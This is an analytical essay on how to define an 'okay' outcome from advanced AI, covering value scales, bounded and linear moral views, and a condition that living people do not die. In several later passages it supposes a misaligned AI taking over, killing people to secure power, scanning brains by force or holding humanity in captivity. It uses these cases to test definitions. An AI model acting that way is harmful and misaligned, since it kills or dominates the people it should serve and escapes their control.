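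When he forced himself to guess, Christiano estimated that valuable unaligned AI would recover 25% of the expected value lost by failing at alignment. He said that more thought could move this estimate to zero or above 90%. Even if the figure were exactly right, it wouldn't determine the chance of reaching 20% of the ideal. That chance would be 25% if one unaligned AI in four created a near-perfect future and the others created nothing of value, but 100% if every unaligned AI created a future worth 25% of the ideal.

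A later reply, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), is more favourable to the AIs. It considers total utilitarianism, the view that the best future has the greatest sum of well-being, whoever enjoys it. On that view, it doesn't matter in itself whether an AI's preferences resemble ours. A civilisation of conscious paperclip makers might enjoy each new paperclip as a person enjoys a luxury watch. The essay also argues that AIs raised largely on human data would probably absorb human concepts of what matters, so their goals needn't be as odd as making paperclips.

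The same essay argues that aligned AI probably wouldn't do much better. Few people are total utilitarians. Many would rather keep nature wild than replace it with data centres full of happy minds, and most of the animals that humans bring into existence are raised to be eaten. If alignment succeeded, people might spend most of their new wealth on comfort for themselves and their families. The essay concludes that alignment work could be good or bad by utilitarian standards, and is plausibly close to neutral. It still describes alignment as clearly good for the people alive now.

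Some of this disagreement with Soares is about facts, such as whether training on human data gives an AI anything like human goals. The rest is partly about whether a lot of value could arise as a side effect. Christiano argued that if we aren't happy with what an AI is trying to achieve, we probably won't get much value from it by accident, because nobody is trying to produce that value. Suppose conscious paperclip makers need only a millionth of the available matter for their minds and turn the rest into paperclips. A civilisation that used all the matter for equally happy minds would contain a million times as much happiness. If value grows in proportion to happiness, the paperclip makers' future is worth at most a millionth of the maximum.

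The two sides also use different comparisons. The 2024 essay compares unaligned AI with what people would actually do with obedient AI, while Yudkowsky compares every future with an ideal in which humanity has grown wiser. An unaligned AI could do about as well as a civilisation of selfish consumers while each achieved 1% of what was possible, in which case neither future would be okay.

### Seven steps from utopia to dystopia

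Bensinger devised a scale that leaves room for such differences, and Soares used it in their 2022 essay to describe how he expected the future to go in four scenarios. The table lists the scale's seven steps. Its last column shows Soares's odds, converted to percentages, for the scenario where humans never build superintelligence or greatly enhance their own minds, and no aliens or alien AIs ever overpower them.

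| Step | What puts a future on this step | Chance if unaided humans keep control |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | It achieves at least 95% of its potential value | 14% |
| Weak Utopia | It loses more than 5%, but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious human civilisations, where people fulfil themselves more and suffer far less pointless harm | 68% |
| Pretty Good | It falls short of that, but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 3% |
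| Conscious Meh | It falls short of Pretty Good but is no worse than an empty universe, and contains a lot of conscious experience | 7% |
| Unconscious Meh | It has the same range of value, with little or no conscious experience | 7% |
| Weak Dystopia | It is worse than an empty universe, but not nearly as bad as possible | 1% |
| Strong Dystopia | It is about as bad as physics allows | Below 0.5% |

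Only the top step of the scale is defined as a percentage. The others depend on comparisons with imagined futures, and Soares and Bensinger don't say what share of the maximum those futures achieve. A Weak Utopia might be worth 90% of the ideal or 2%, so we can't tell where Yudkowsky's 20% belongs on the scale. Someone who thinks the best possible lives are only slightly better than ours might call even a Pretty Good future okay, while someone who thinks they are a thousand times better would reject it, along with many Weak Utopias.

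Soares ranks the four scenarios from best to worst: aligned superintelligence, humans without superintelligence, a random alien species with its own aligned superintelligence, and misaligned AI. He guesses that each step down loses a great deal of value. He warns that his probabilities are unstable, off-the-cuff guesses not based on a model, but he offers them because they are more precise than words like "unlikely".

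He ranks aligned superintelligence first because deciding what the future should contain is a subtle problem, and human minds can hold fewer than ten things in working memory. A superintelligence might keep track of millions of complex thoughts and how they relate to one another. It could set up some protections and let people decide much of the rest.

Unaided humans could do a lot of the same work slowly, in large numbers, as long as dissatisfied groups remained free to leave and try something else. This is why their chance of reaching one of the two kinds of utopia is 82% in the table, if they keep control. But Soares thinks they would probably lose control to somebody more intelligent. He gives a 50% chance that evolved aliens would overpower them, a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens would, and a 20% chance that humans would keep control. Their overall chance of keeping control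 and reaching a utopia is therefore about 16%.

Soares expects aliens because humanity seems to have appeared fairly early in the history of the universe. If intelligent life were extremely rare, we could have appeared at almost any time that conditions allowed. If it is common, expanding civilisations will eventually occupy everything, so new species can only arise early. Our early arrival is therefore some evidence that aliens exist, probably more than 100 million light years away. Soares calls this evidence weak to moderate, which seems like too little to support an 80% chance of being conquered.

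His guesses are also slightly inconsistent. He writes that giving up superintelligence would make the future "orders of magnitude" worse than using it well. Yet a 14% chance of at least 95% of the ideal is worth at least 13% of the ideal. Allowing for the 80% chance of conquest reduces that to 2.6%, so the loss is less than fortyfold. He calls the numbers rough, so this isn't a serious error, but it is a reason not to rely on them much.

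Aliens come third because they would probably share some but not all of our values. Soares thinks humans developed unusually wide sympathies because our ancestors depended on people outside their families, weren't clever enough to calculate the benefit of each favour, and became powerful before evolution could narrow their concern again. Other species may have had different histories. He puts the odds at only one to two or one to three that many advanced alien species feel anything. He expects most of their futures to be Pretty Good or one of the two kinds of Meh, with few utopias or dystopias.

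Misaligned AI comes last. Evolution shaped both us and the aliens to leave descendants, mostly while living in societies, through a small set of genes. Developers instead push an AI to become capable as quickly as possible, which Soares thinks is less likely to produce a goal we would recognise as worthwhile. He confidently expects Unconscious Meh, a universe full of some tiny, pointless pattern. He is 90% sure that fewer than 1% of hundreds of independently produced superintelligences would be conscious.

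That part of the ranking is open to doubt. Today's AI systems, unlike any alien, have learned from billions of pages of human writing, so an AI might be closer to human values than a species from another galaxy would be. Learning from us could also make it worse. One reader of the scale gave misaligned AI a 60% chance of Unconscious Meh, 10% of Conscious Meh and 30% of Weak Dystopia, on the theory that an AI trained to predict people might pursue a distorted version of something human. A universe full of badly copied people might contain suffering, unlike a universe of paperclips.

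The claim about consciousness is even less secure. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* points to octopuses, which many people believe are conscious. Their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness may have evolved at least twice. This is stronger evidence for conscious aliens than for conscious AI, because octopuses and humans are both evolved animals. But under many theories, consciousness depends on how a mind processes information rather than what it is made of, so an AI could qualify. To be 90% sure that nearly all superintelligences would feel nothing, we would need a better theory of consciousness than any published so far.

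### Three futures that test the idea

In the first scenario, the reachable universe belongs to happy minds that are nothing like us. They live as software, have deep friendships, and spend centuries on an art form that no human could perceive. A cosmopolitan wouldn't rate this future lower just because the minds aren't human. Soares expects the best possible future to look unrecognisably alien, so this one could be okay and might even be close to the ideal. But the rating also depends on what the minds' happiness consists of. If they feel only a single unchanging pleasure, someone who values nothing but pleasure might still give the future the highest rating, while someone who also values friendship, discovery or freedom would rate it far lower.

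Suppose the galaxies are full of intelligent machines that build cities, prove theorems and trade with one another, but feel nothing. Soares uses a thought experiment to show that something can be very good at getting results without having any inner life. In it, a time machine tries a random series of actions and, unless the universe ends up full of paperclips, resets everything and tries another. The machine would seem to overcome every obstacle with brilliant planning, although it never thinks or feels.

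If only experience matters, the machines' future is worth no more than an empty universe. Soares compares a world without conscious minds to a gallery with nobody in it to see the art. But he isn't sure that only experience matters. He finds it plausible that, on reflection, people would value unfeeling aliens with a rich history and a wildly strange culture, especially as company for us. If satisfied preferences count whether or not anyone feels them, the machines' future might be very valuable. It could therefore score anything from zero to well above 20%, depending on an ethical question that learning more about the machines wouldn't answer.

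In the last future, every star supports billions of contented humans who live almost the same pleasant life. If each life is about as good as that of a fairly happy person in 2022, and repetition doesn't reduce the future's value, this future is Pretty Good on Bensinger's scale. Whether it is okay then depends on how much better lives would be in the ideal future. Assuming both futures have the same number of people, this one would score 25% and pass if the ideal lives were four times as good, but would score 10% and fail if they were ten times as good.

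Repetition may greatly reduce this value, however. Someone who thinks the second copy of a life adds almost nothing to the first would value all these galaxies at little more than one small town. Variety alone doesn't make a future valuable, since Soares's puppet shows are all different and still worthless. But a person who cares about discovery, or about the range of ways a life can go well, has good reason to prefer the strange software minds with their unintelligible art to a universe of humans all having the same nice day.

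## What it means to get a fraction of the possible value

Rating a universe of pleasant, similar lives at 25% or 10% of the ideal assumes that value comes in amounts, on a scale with a zero, a maximum and a unit. The percentage depends heavily on where zero is set. For example, water at 20 °C is 20% of the way from freezing to boiling, but measured from absolute zero, it is at 79% of its boiling temperature. We have no instrument for measuring how good a future is, so anyone who rates one at 20% of the maximum has to explain why that number is right.

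### Measuring value with gambles

Moorhouse and MacAskill measure the value of a future by comparing it with gambles. They give extinction the value 0 and the best feasible future, defined as the one at the 99.99th percentile, the value 1. Any other future has value p if it is as good as a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. Extinction here means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. A morally valuable civilisation of AIs that had killed us would therefore score above 0, although it would fail Yudkowsky's separate condition about people alive now.

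Common-sense utopia is a good test case. Its people have peace, happiness, freedom, many cultures to choose from, and science that advances without endangering the world, while animals and artificial minds suffer very little. To find its value, we compare it with gambles on the best feasible future. If it is better than a 10% chance of that future but worse than a 40% chance, its value is between 0.1 and 0.4, and further comparisons narrow the range.

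A future worth 20% is therefore exactly as good as a gamble with a one-in-five chance of the best feasible future and a four-in-five chance of extinction. This makes the threshold for "okay" seem much less demanding. Many people would think a guaranteed common-sense utopia is far better than that gamble, and if they are right, the utopia is worth more than 20%.

Forethought's summary of the essay offers a similar choice between a certain common-sense utopia and a 10% chance of the best future, with extinction "in a few hundred years" otherwise. Moorhouse and MacAskill's own intuitions strongly favour the certain utopia, but they conclude that these intuitions are mistaken. Delaying extinction helps because immediate extinction would kill everyone alive today, and horror at those deaths could distort a judgement about the long-term future. The delay also makes that outcome slightly better,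 since a few more centuries of human life have some value, but the difference is negligible on a linear view.

Their two named thresholds also correspond to gambles. A "mostly great" future is at least as good as a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction. A "near-best" future is at least as good as the same gamble with a 90% chance of the best future. No threshold on this scale is special, because ten more points always equal ten percentage points of probability moved from extinction to the best future.

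### What the scale assumes

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, showed when a ranking of gambles can be turned into numbers like these. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply their result to moral views, which have to rank prospects, meaning sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The ranking must meet four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
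- Transitivity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a 30% chance of A is better than a 30% chance of B, provided that the other 70% is the same in both cases.

A ranking that meets all four conditions determines the numbers except for the zero point and the size of the unit, which we can choose freely, as we do when we measure temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Setting extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 fixes both.

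The scale ranks prospects by how good they are, but someone may think it wrong to choose the better one. A 40% chance of the best feasible future is a better prospect than a guaranteed future worth 30% as much, so we should hope for it. A person could still refuse the gamble because they think nobody has the right to risk everyone's future. People can therefore use the scale even if they reject consequentialism, the theory that only outcomes determine whether an act is right.

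Measuring value this way also mixes the amount of good in a future with attitudes to risk. Suppose two people agree that some future contains a fifth as much happiness as the best one. The first is neutral about risk and values it at 20%. The second thinks that securing a moderate amount of happiness matters more than a chance of a huge amount. This person would trade the future only for at least a 50% chance of the best one, and so values it at 50% on the gamble scale. Both rankings can meet all four conditions. It is unclear from Yudkowsky's phrase "cosmopolitan value" whether caution should count in this way, and whether a future is okay could depend on the answer.

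### The missing zero in Yudkowsky's definition

Yudkowsky's definition on Manifold sets the top of the scale at the value of a positive Singularity but doesn't define zero. Some choices of zero would be absurd. If zero were the worst feasible future, and that future were as bad as the best is good, extinction would score 50% and pass the 20% threshold.

He presumably takes zero to be something like extinction or an empty universe. These often amount to the same thing, but they could differ if aliens would settle our galaxies after we had gone. Suppose the ideal human future is worth 100 units more than an empty universe, and the aliens would create 30 units with the same galaxies. If we count from an empty universe, a human future worth 40 units gets 40% of the maximum. If we count from extinction, it gets only 10 of a possible 70 units, or about 14%, because the aliens would have created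 30 units anyway. So this future is okay only if we count from an empty universe. In what follows, we count from extinction and assume that nobody else would make good use of the galaxies if we didn't.

### Share times efficiency

It is tempting to read "20% of the value" as "20% of the universe". Even on a linear view, this is only true if civilisation uses its share perfectly. Value is roughly the share of resources multiplied by the efficiency with which civilisation uses them, where 100% efficiency means getting as much value from each star as the ideal future would. The following futures all tie at 20%:

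- People control a fifth of the galaxies and use them perfectly.
- People control all the galaxies but get only a fifth of the possible value from each.
- People control half the galaxies and use them at 40% efficiency.

The multiplication assumes that what happens in one region doesn't change the value of another. This is only approximately true, because a larger civilisation can gain from specialisation and trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect such gains to level off at very large scales. They reject superlinear views, on which value grows faster than resources, partly because these would justify accepting a high risk of extinction for a chance to settle space slightly sooner. If value grew with the square of resources, 20% of the galaxies would provide only 4% of the maximum value, and reaching 20% of the value would take about 45% of the galaxies.

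Efficiency could be very low even in a universe full of happy people. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the value different uses of resources produce, per unit of resources, probably has a fat tail, so that the best uses are many times better than nearly all the others. The best use might be a planet with a very long history, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. If the best use produces 100 times as much value from each star as ordinary happy lives do, a civilisation of happy people in every reachable galaxy would achieve only 1% of the possible value.

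The essay supports this with reports of extreme experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. Dostoevsky thought a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy might be worth ten years of life. The essay admits that both were probably exaggerating. It also cites a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This suggests that intensity varies widely even among people's most intense experiences, but intensity isn't the same as value, and nobody can reliably remember such ratios.

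The argument doesn't need much confidence in that evidence. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance that the best uses are 1,000 times as good as ordinary ones, and otherwise thinks all uses are equally good. They should expect the best uses to be about 100 times as good on average. But they would still think it 90% likely that ordinary happy lives are close to ideal, so the calculation affects expected value more than the chance of passing a threshold.

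### When extra resources add less and less

Value may not be proportional to resources. A logarithmic curve illustrates one alternative, on which each doubling of resources eventually adds the same amount of value. Take 10^22 reachable stars, suppose that people use every star they have perfectly, and let the value of n stars be

log(1 + n) / log(1 + 10^22).

The formula gives 0 for no stars and 1 for all of them. A future reaches 20% with about 25,000 stars, because 20% of 22 is 4.4, and 10^4.4 is about 25,000. A share of 0.00002% of the stars is 2 × 10^15 stars, and the logarithm of that number is 15.3, which is 70% of 22. So a share that would be almost worthless on a linear view gets most of the maximum value here.

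The curve is only an illustration, and its results depend heavily on using one star as the unit. If the unit is one galaxy, and there are 20 billion galaxies in total, reaching 20% of the possible value takes about 115 galaxies, or roughly two billion times as many stars as before. A share of 0.00002% then gives 35% of the value instead of 70%. No physical fact makes the star the right unit, so anyone who defends a logarithmic view also has to defend their choice of unit.

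A logarithm also rises without limit. On a bounded view, value can't exceed some maximum, however many resources are used. On the curve n / (n + 1), for example, where n is the number of stars, one star gives half the maximum, four give 80% and nine give 90%. The table compares this curve with the other two, assuming perfect use of every star.

| Resources | Linear view | Logarithmic illustration | Bounded illustration |
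|---|---|---|---|
| One star | 10^-20 % | 1.4% | 50% |
| 25,000 stars | 2.5 × 10^-16 % | 20% | 99.996% |
| One average galaxy | 5 × 10^-9 % | 53% | Almost 100% |
| 0.00002% of all stars | 0.00002% | 70% | Almost 100% |
| 20% of all stars | 20% | 97% | Almost 100% |

Waste also matters much less on the last two curves. A civilisation that used every reachable star at 20% efficiency would still get 97% on the logarithmic curve, because this is equivalent to using 2 × 10^21 stars perfectly. On a linear view, it would get 20%, which is right at the threshold.

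A future's percentage of the best attainable value compares it with what was possible and doesn't measure how it would feel to live there. In *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns that people may imagine a future with a minute fraction of that value as barren or neutral. Common-sense utopia might get such a fraction, but its joy and freedom would be real, and could far exceed all the good that people have enjoyed so far.

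### Why some people want a bound

Total utilitarianism is the standard linear view. It is appealing because a happy life adds the same value however many other happy lives there are. But it has trouble with gambles. Suppose we must choose between common-sense utopia for certain and a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise. Common-sense utopia uses one solar system, so on a linear view it is worth at most one part in 10^22 of the maximum. The gamble is worth about one part in 100,000, which makes it roughly 10^17 times as good. Philosophers call such results fanatical. A low upper limit on value avoids this result, because common-sense utopia can then be worth half the maximum or more.

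The effect of a limit on value depends on what the limit applies to. The most natural bounded view limits the value of the whole universe, including everything beyond our reach. *Non Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas) points out that the observable universe is probably just a small part of the whole, and that our biosphere may be one of infinitely many. Humanity would then add a tiny amount to a huge existing total. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so the view is effectively linear for our purposes. If the rest of the universe already contains a million times as much good as we could ever add, then adding a fifth of our maximum is worth almost exactly a fifth as much as adding all of it.

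To escape this, the limit has to apply only to the difference humanity makes. But then the view can favor a plan that is worse for the universe as a whole. Suppose distant aliens have created either 0 or 4 units of good, with equal chances. Plan A adds 5 units in either case, so the universe ends up with 5 or 9. Plan B adds 10 units if the aliens have created nothing and 2 if they have created 4, so the universe ends up with 10 or 6. Plan B is the better gamble for the universe, since an equal chance of 6 or 10 beats an equal chance of 5 or 9. But if we apply the curve n / (n + 1) to our own contribution alone, Plan A scores 0.83 and Plan B averages only 0.79. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this kind of result a serious problem for such views.

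### A limit on each kind of life

A newer proposal, Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), limits the value of each kind of experience. It is a draft by MacAskill, based on work with Christian Tarsney. It represents all possible kinds of experience as points laid out like the colours on a colour wheel. Each good experience lights up its own point and a small area around it. More experiences of the same kind make the area brighter, but each eventually adds less, and the brightness has an upper limit. The value of a world is the total light from good experiences minus a similar total for bad ones.

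On this view, a future can have plenty of resources, use them kindly and still get a low score. Suppose the wheel has 100 regions of equal size, and all the lives that humans would think of creating fall within ten of them. People then can't get more than 10% of the maximum value, however many galaxies they fill with such lives, and 10% doesn't count as "okay". MacAskill said in reply to comments on the draft that even a future of only joyful and highly diverse lives might achieve just a small fraction of the possible value.

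On this view, a second identical life adds almost as much value as the first, and the returns fall off only when there are very many copies. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that moving from a universe of identical best lives to a more varied one makes some people worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill answered that most of us would choose a long life of varied wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the single best one, even if we could never get bored. That is a fair reason to care about variety, but it won't persuade people who don't share the preference. Another commenter raised a problem that other bounded views also face. In an infinite and varied universe, every region of the wheel might already be as bright as it can get, and then nothing humanity did would add any value.

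### Counting good and bad things separately or together

A future will probably contain some bad things, such as lives full of suffering, and a bounded view can count these in two ways. Let f be the bounded curve, g the amount of good and b the amount of bad. If we count the good and the bad separately, we apply f to each and then subtract, so the value is f(g) − f(b). If we count them jointly, we subtract the bad from the good first and apply f to what is left, so the value is f(g − b).

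The two formulas can rank the same futures in opposite orders. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad with another that has 5 units of good and no bad. With the curve f(n) = n / (n + 1), separate counting gives the first future 10/11 − 1/2, or 0.41, while joint counting gives it f(9), or 0.9. The second future gets 0.83 either way, so it is much better than the first under separate counting but slightly worse under joint counting.

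The gap between separate and joint counting is enormous in a large universe. Suppose civilisation fills all 10^22 stars with flourishing, except for one that has as much suffering as each of the others has flourishing. One star in 10^22 is a tiny share, equivalent to about four millionths of a cent out of the world's wealth of about $400 trillion. Joint counting therefore leaves the future's value at almost 100%. Separate counting cuts it to 50%, because the good is so near its limit that more flourishing would add almost nothing, while the first star of suffering takes away half. Four stars of suffering bring the value down to 20%, and any more would put it below Yudkowsky's threshold.

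Each method has unpleasant implications. If happiness and suffering are counted separately and the harm of suffering has a limit, more suffering hardly matters in a world that is already terrible. On the same curve, going from a thousand stars of suffering to a million subtracts less than 0.001, while a hundredth of a star's worth of happiness adds nearly 0.01, so creating the suffering to get the happiness would count as an improvement. If the harm of suffering has no limit, a small chance of a horrible future can outweigh a near-certainty of a wonderful one. For example, if the worst feasible future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good, extinction would be better than accepting a chance of just over one in 10,000 of the worst future in exchange for otherwise getting the best.

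Joint counting shares the second problem, and it can also make a small addition matter implausibly much. Suppose a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancel a million galaxies of happiness, for a total of 0. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would raise the total to 50%, making the whole future mostly great. Adding one star of suffering instead would make the future much worse than extinction.

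Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view easygoing if, under it, many different futures come close to the best in value. They conclude that, of the views they examine, only joint counting with a low limit on the difference humanity makes is easygoing. They call the others fussy, because under those views a future is mostly great only if it uses nearly all its resources extremely well or contains almost no suffering.

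A limit in the middle range can be less fussy than this suggests. Suppose it takes 10^20 stars, or 1% of the total, to get halfway to the limit. With separate counting, a future without suffering would then reach 20% of the maximum with a quarter of a percent of the stars, and a civilisation that used all of them could let nearly 4% go to suffering and still reach 20%. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that a higher limit loses the main reason for having one, which was to count common-sense utopia as a very good future. Under this limit, common-sense utopia would be worth only about one part in 10^20. The limit would therefore need some other defence, but it shows that a future can fall far short of perfection and still do well enough on a bounded view.

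### Averaging across moral views

Few people are certain which of these views is right, so a natural response is to try averaging them. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with three utilitarian views, each assigned an illustrative one-third chance of being correct.

| Future | No bounds (linear) | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
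| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | -1 | -1 | -10,000 |

The average for common-sense utopia is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3, or about 0.53. That would make it mostly great, and about as good as a 53% chance of the best feasible future and a 47% chance of extinction.

This average depends on an arbitrary choice. Each view lets us compare its own gaps with one another, but not with the gaps on another view. We put extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 in every column, which assumes that the gap between them matters equally on all three views. We could equally well multiply every number in one column by 1,000, which would leave that view's ranking of prospects unchanged but give the view far more influence on the average.

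We might assume instead that the gap between extinction and the worst feasible future matters equally on all three. We then divide the last column by 10,000 so that the worst feasible future is -1 in every column. This reduces the best feasible future in the last column to 0.0001. The averages are now 0.67 for the best feasible future and 0.27 for common-sense utopia, so common-sense utopia gets 40% of the value of the best feasible future.

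Another method is to compare the views in pairs. The linear view and the one bounded only above both count suffering without limit, so we can assume that the worst future is equally bad on both, at -10,000. On the linear view, the best future is as good as the worst is bad, which puts it at 10,000 and common-sense utopia at 1. The two bounded views agree about everything between extinction and the upper limit, so their positive values don't change. The average across the three views is now about 3,334 for the best feasible future and 0.87 for common-sense utopia, or 0.026% of the best. Changing the method of comparison, without changing any of the views, has moved common-sense utopia from mostly great to nearly worthless relative to the best feasible future.

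Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first method because of how discoveries in astronomy would affect it. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe we could affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. On a linear view, this makes the best feasible future over a billion times more valuable. If that future's value is still set to 1, any fixed benefit, such as a million happy lives, scores less than a billionth of what it did before. A linear view would therefore lose nearly all its influence over ordinary choices because the universe turned out to be bigger, which seems absurd.

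Moorhouse and MacAskill find two other methods more plausible. One is the comparison in pairs. The other gives every view the same typical spread of values over a fixed range of possible outcomes, so that no view has higher stakes than another in general. Both methods make the gap between extinction and the best future larger on the linear view than on the bounded ones. But Moorhouse and MacAskill mention an argument for giving linear views very little influence. Before knowing anything about our universe, someone with a linear view would have most wanted influence in possible universes where people can create vastly more value, perhaps an infinite amount, and might have traded away their influence in ours to get it. They don't claim to have settled the matter, and the choice of method can reverse the ranking of a safe plan and an ambitious one.

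A trader in Yudkowsky's market can avoid most of this difficulty. Suppose the trader thinks humanity's ideal reflection is equally likely to end in each of the three views. Common-sense utopia passes the 20% threshold on the two bounded views and fails on the linear one, so it has a two-thirds chance of counting as good enough. The trader doesn't have to compare amounts of value between views. The difficulty returns only if people would still be unsure after ideal reflection and would themselves want some average of the views.

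### Views that have no such scale

Some reasonable moral views can't give every future a number, partly because they don't always rank two prospects. Someone might be sure that a future much freer but much less equal than ours is better than a 10% chance of the best feasible future and worse than a 40% chance, but not find it better than, worse than or exactly as good as any chance in between. More thought might not help, because on their view there may be no fact about which is better. In that case, there is no answer to whether this future achieves 20% of the maximum value. Moorhouse and MacAskill call completeness, the assumption that any two prospects can be compared, very substantive. They mostly set aside views that reject it, without claiming that those views are unreasonable.

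Continuity can also fail. Suppose someone thinks that a happy life without freedom is better than no life, but that no amount of such happiness could make up for losing even the smallest chance of a free civilisation. A happy but unfree future must then be worth more than 0, because it is better than extinction, but less than every positive fraction, however small, and no ordinary number meets both conditions.

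Infinite value causes similar trouble. If a civilisation might create infinite good, then on a linear view every finite future achieves 0% of the maximum. A world's total value can also be undefined. *The Saturation View* describes one world with infinitely many people at well-being +2 and infinitely many at -1, and another with infinitely many at +1 and infinitely many at -2. The first seems clearly better, but neither has a definite total, so we can't say what 20% of either would be.

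Some people reject the idea that one outcome can be better than another from an impartial standpoint. MacAskill suspects that they still need some substitute for it to explain why a future with a trillion tortured people is worse than one with a billion who are slightly unhappy. That is plausible, but a substitute that can rank such extreme cases may be far too rough to express a future's value as a percentage of the best attainable.

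People with any of these views can still often tell whether a future is good enough. To test a future against a 20% threshold, they only have to compare it with a gamble that has a 20% chance of the best future and an 80% chance of extinction. Someone may be quite sure that a free but unequal civilisation is better than that gamble, even if they can't say whether it is worth 30% or 60% as much as the best future.

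## The condition that people alive now do not die

An AI could pass the 20% threshold after killing everyone on Earth. Suppose it kills all eight billion of us painlessly, then fills the reachable galaxies with conscious beings who get half of the possible value from each star. If a hundred billion of them live around each of 10^22 stars, there are 10^33 alive at any one time, and the dead are less than one part in 10^23 of that number. On a linear view, their deaths leave the score at almost exactly 50%. Setting a low limit on value doesn't rule this future out either, because the new civilisation would reach the limit with or without us. Only the floor, which requires that people alive now do not die, rules it out, and no amount of other value can make up for failing that requirement.

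### Why anyone would want a floor

Yudkowsky's post on Manifold doesn't explain why he includes this condition, and someone who judges outcomes only by their total value has no reason to include it. One reason to want it is the duty not to kill. It would be wrong to kill a childless couple so that their house could go to people who would have six happy children, even if this increased total happiness. Killing eight billion people to make room for a better civilisation seems wrong for the same reason.

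But the duty not to kill concerns what somebody does, so it would justify a narrower floor that counted only killings. The floor here counts deaths from any cause, since people can "suffer death" from a heart attack as well as from a hostile AI.

The person-affecting view, on which only the interests of existing people matter, offers broader support for the floor. On this view, killing eight billion people is terrible for each of them, while failing to create 10^33 others harms nobody, because those others never exist. But the same reasoning undermines the 20% threshold, because if merely possible people have no claims on us, it hardly matters whether anyone ever settles the galaxies. The view can therefore justify Yudkowsky's definition only as one part of a mixed morality.

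The condition also serves the interests of the people who bear the risk. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who asks the passengers whether to jump the car across a bridge that is opening, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. The driver at least asks, whereas AI companies have asked almost none of the people whose lives they may be risking.

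The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest risk of extinction from AI that a person would accept their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

However, people's interests are a weak basis for a strict rule. People accept some risk of death whenever they drive to work, and a patient may reasonably accept a large one for a cure. Everyone alive now will also die eventually if nothing changes. Their interests could therefore justify taking a large risk with AI if success meant much longer lives.

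### What counts as failing

Read literally, the floor cannot be met, because about 170,000 people die every day. Yudkowsky presumably meant that people in general shouldn't die because of AI, but this still leaves several cases unclear.

**Painless replacement** is the easiest case to judge. "Suffer death" just means "die", so a future fails the condition if an AI kills everyone in their sleep, no matter how good the civilisation that replaces them is.

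Suppose an AI scans everyone's brain, destroying it in the process, and runs the copies as software. Nobody has died if a person survives wherever their memories and character continue, but everyone has if a person is a living human body. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* allows for this sort of uncertainty by considering treatment that is "effectively killing" people. An AI could avoid much of the problem by scanning only volunteers. If it scanned everyone by force, people who regard the process as death would have good reason to say that the condition had not been met.

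**Killing and later revival.** Redwood Research says an AI might kill large numbers of people during a takeover because doing so could make the takeover more likely to succeed and could help the AI keep power afterwards. Suppose the AI preserves the victims' brains and revives everyone in perfect health a century later. They lose no years of life, and many will live far longer than they otherwise would have. If death means a permanent end, they didn't die. But until they were revived, nobody could have known whether the future was okay, because the AI might have changed its plans.

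If an AI killed 3% of humanity, 240 million people would die, about three times the death toll of the Second World War. Few people would call that okay. But roughly as many people die in four ordinary years, so if the AI then ended nearly all other deaths, it would soon have saved more people than it killed. The condition that people alive now do not die needs its own numerical threshold, which Yudkowsky doesn't give.

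**Comfortable captivity.** Nobody dies here, so the verdict depends on whether captivity is an "awful fate". One commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety write, imagined a human emperor who gives everyone eternal life in luxury but brainwashes them to be grateful. The commenter thought this was arguably much better than the present world, with all its death and suffering. The captives would agree, but the brainwashing makes their opinion poor evidence. Their comfort would also last only as long as the emperor wanted.

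At the present rate of 62 million deaths a year, about three billion people would die during a fifty-year delay of AI, most of them people alive today. Yudkowsky's market includes two answers, A and B, that involve delaying AI, perhaps for decades, and he lists both as ways to reach an okay outcome. So either deaths from old age don't violate the condition, or "existing humans" means the people alive when AGI arrives.

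### The exception for a wiser civilisation

Answer L, in which our civilisation crashes and a wiser one later builds AGI, makes the second reading less likely. If only people alive at the arrival of AGI counted, the victims of the crash would already be dead and the floor wouldn't apply to them. Yet Yudkowsky thought he needed an exception, and wrote in the answer on Manifold that the outcome "will be said to count as 'okay' even if many current humans die". So he seems to have meant people alive now, and not to have been thinking of natural deaths when he wrote A and B.

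The exception also weakens the floor. Suppose a nuclear war kills five billion people, and the survivors' descendants build an aligned AI and achieve 60% of the ideal. Under answer L, that outcome is okay. But if a misaligned AI kills five billion people before the survivors regain control, and their descendants achieve the same 60%, the outcome is not okay under answer L, even though just as many people died and the future is just as good.

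The exception makes some sense if the floor is about what AI does to people, since the war in the first case had nothing to do with AGI. But then the floor only requires that AI not kill people alive now, which is close to the duty not to kill, and doesn't guarantee that they will survive.

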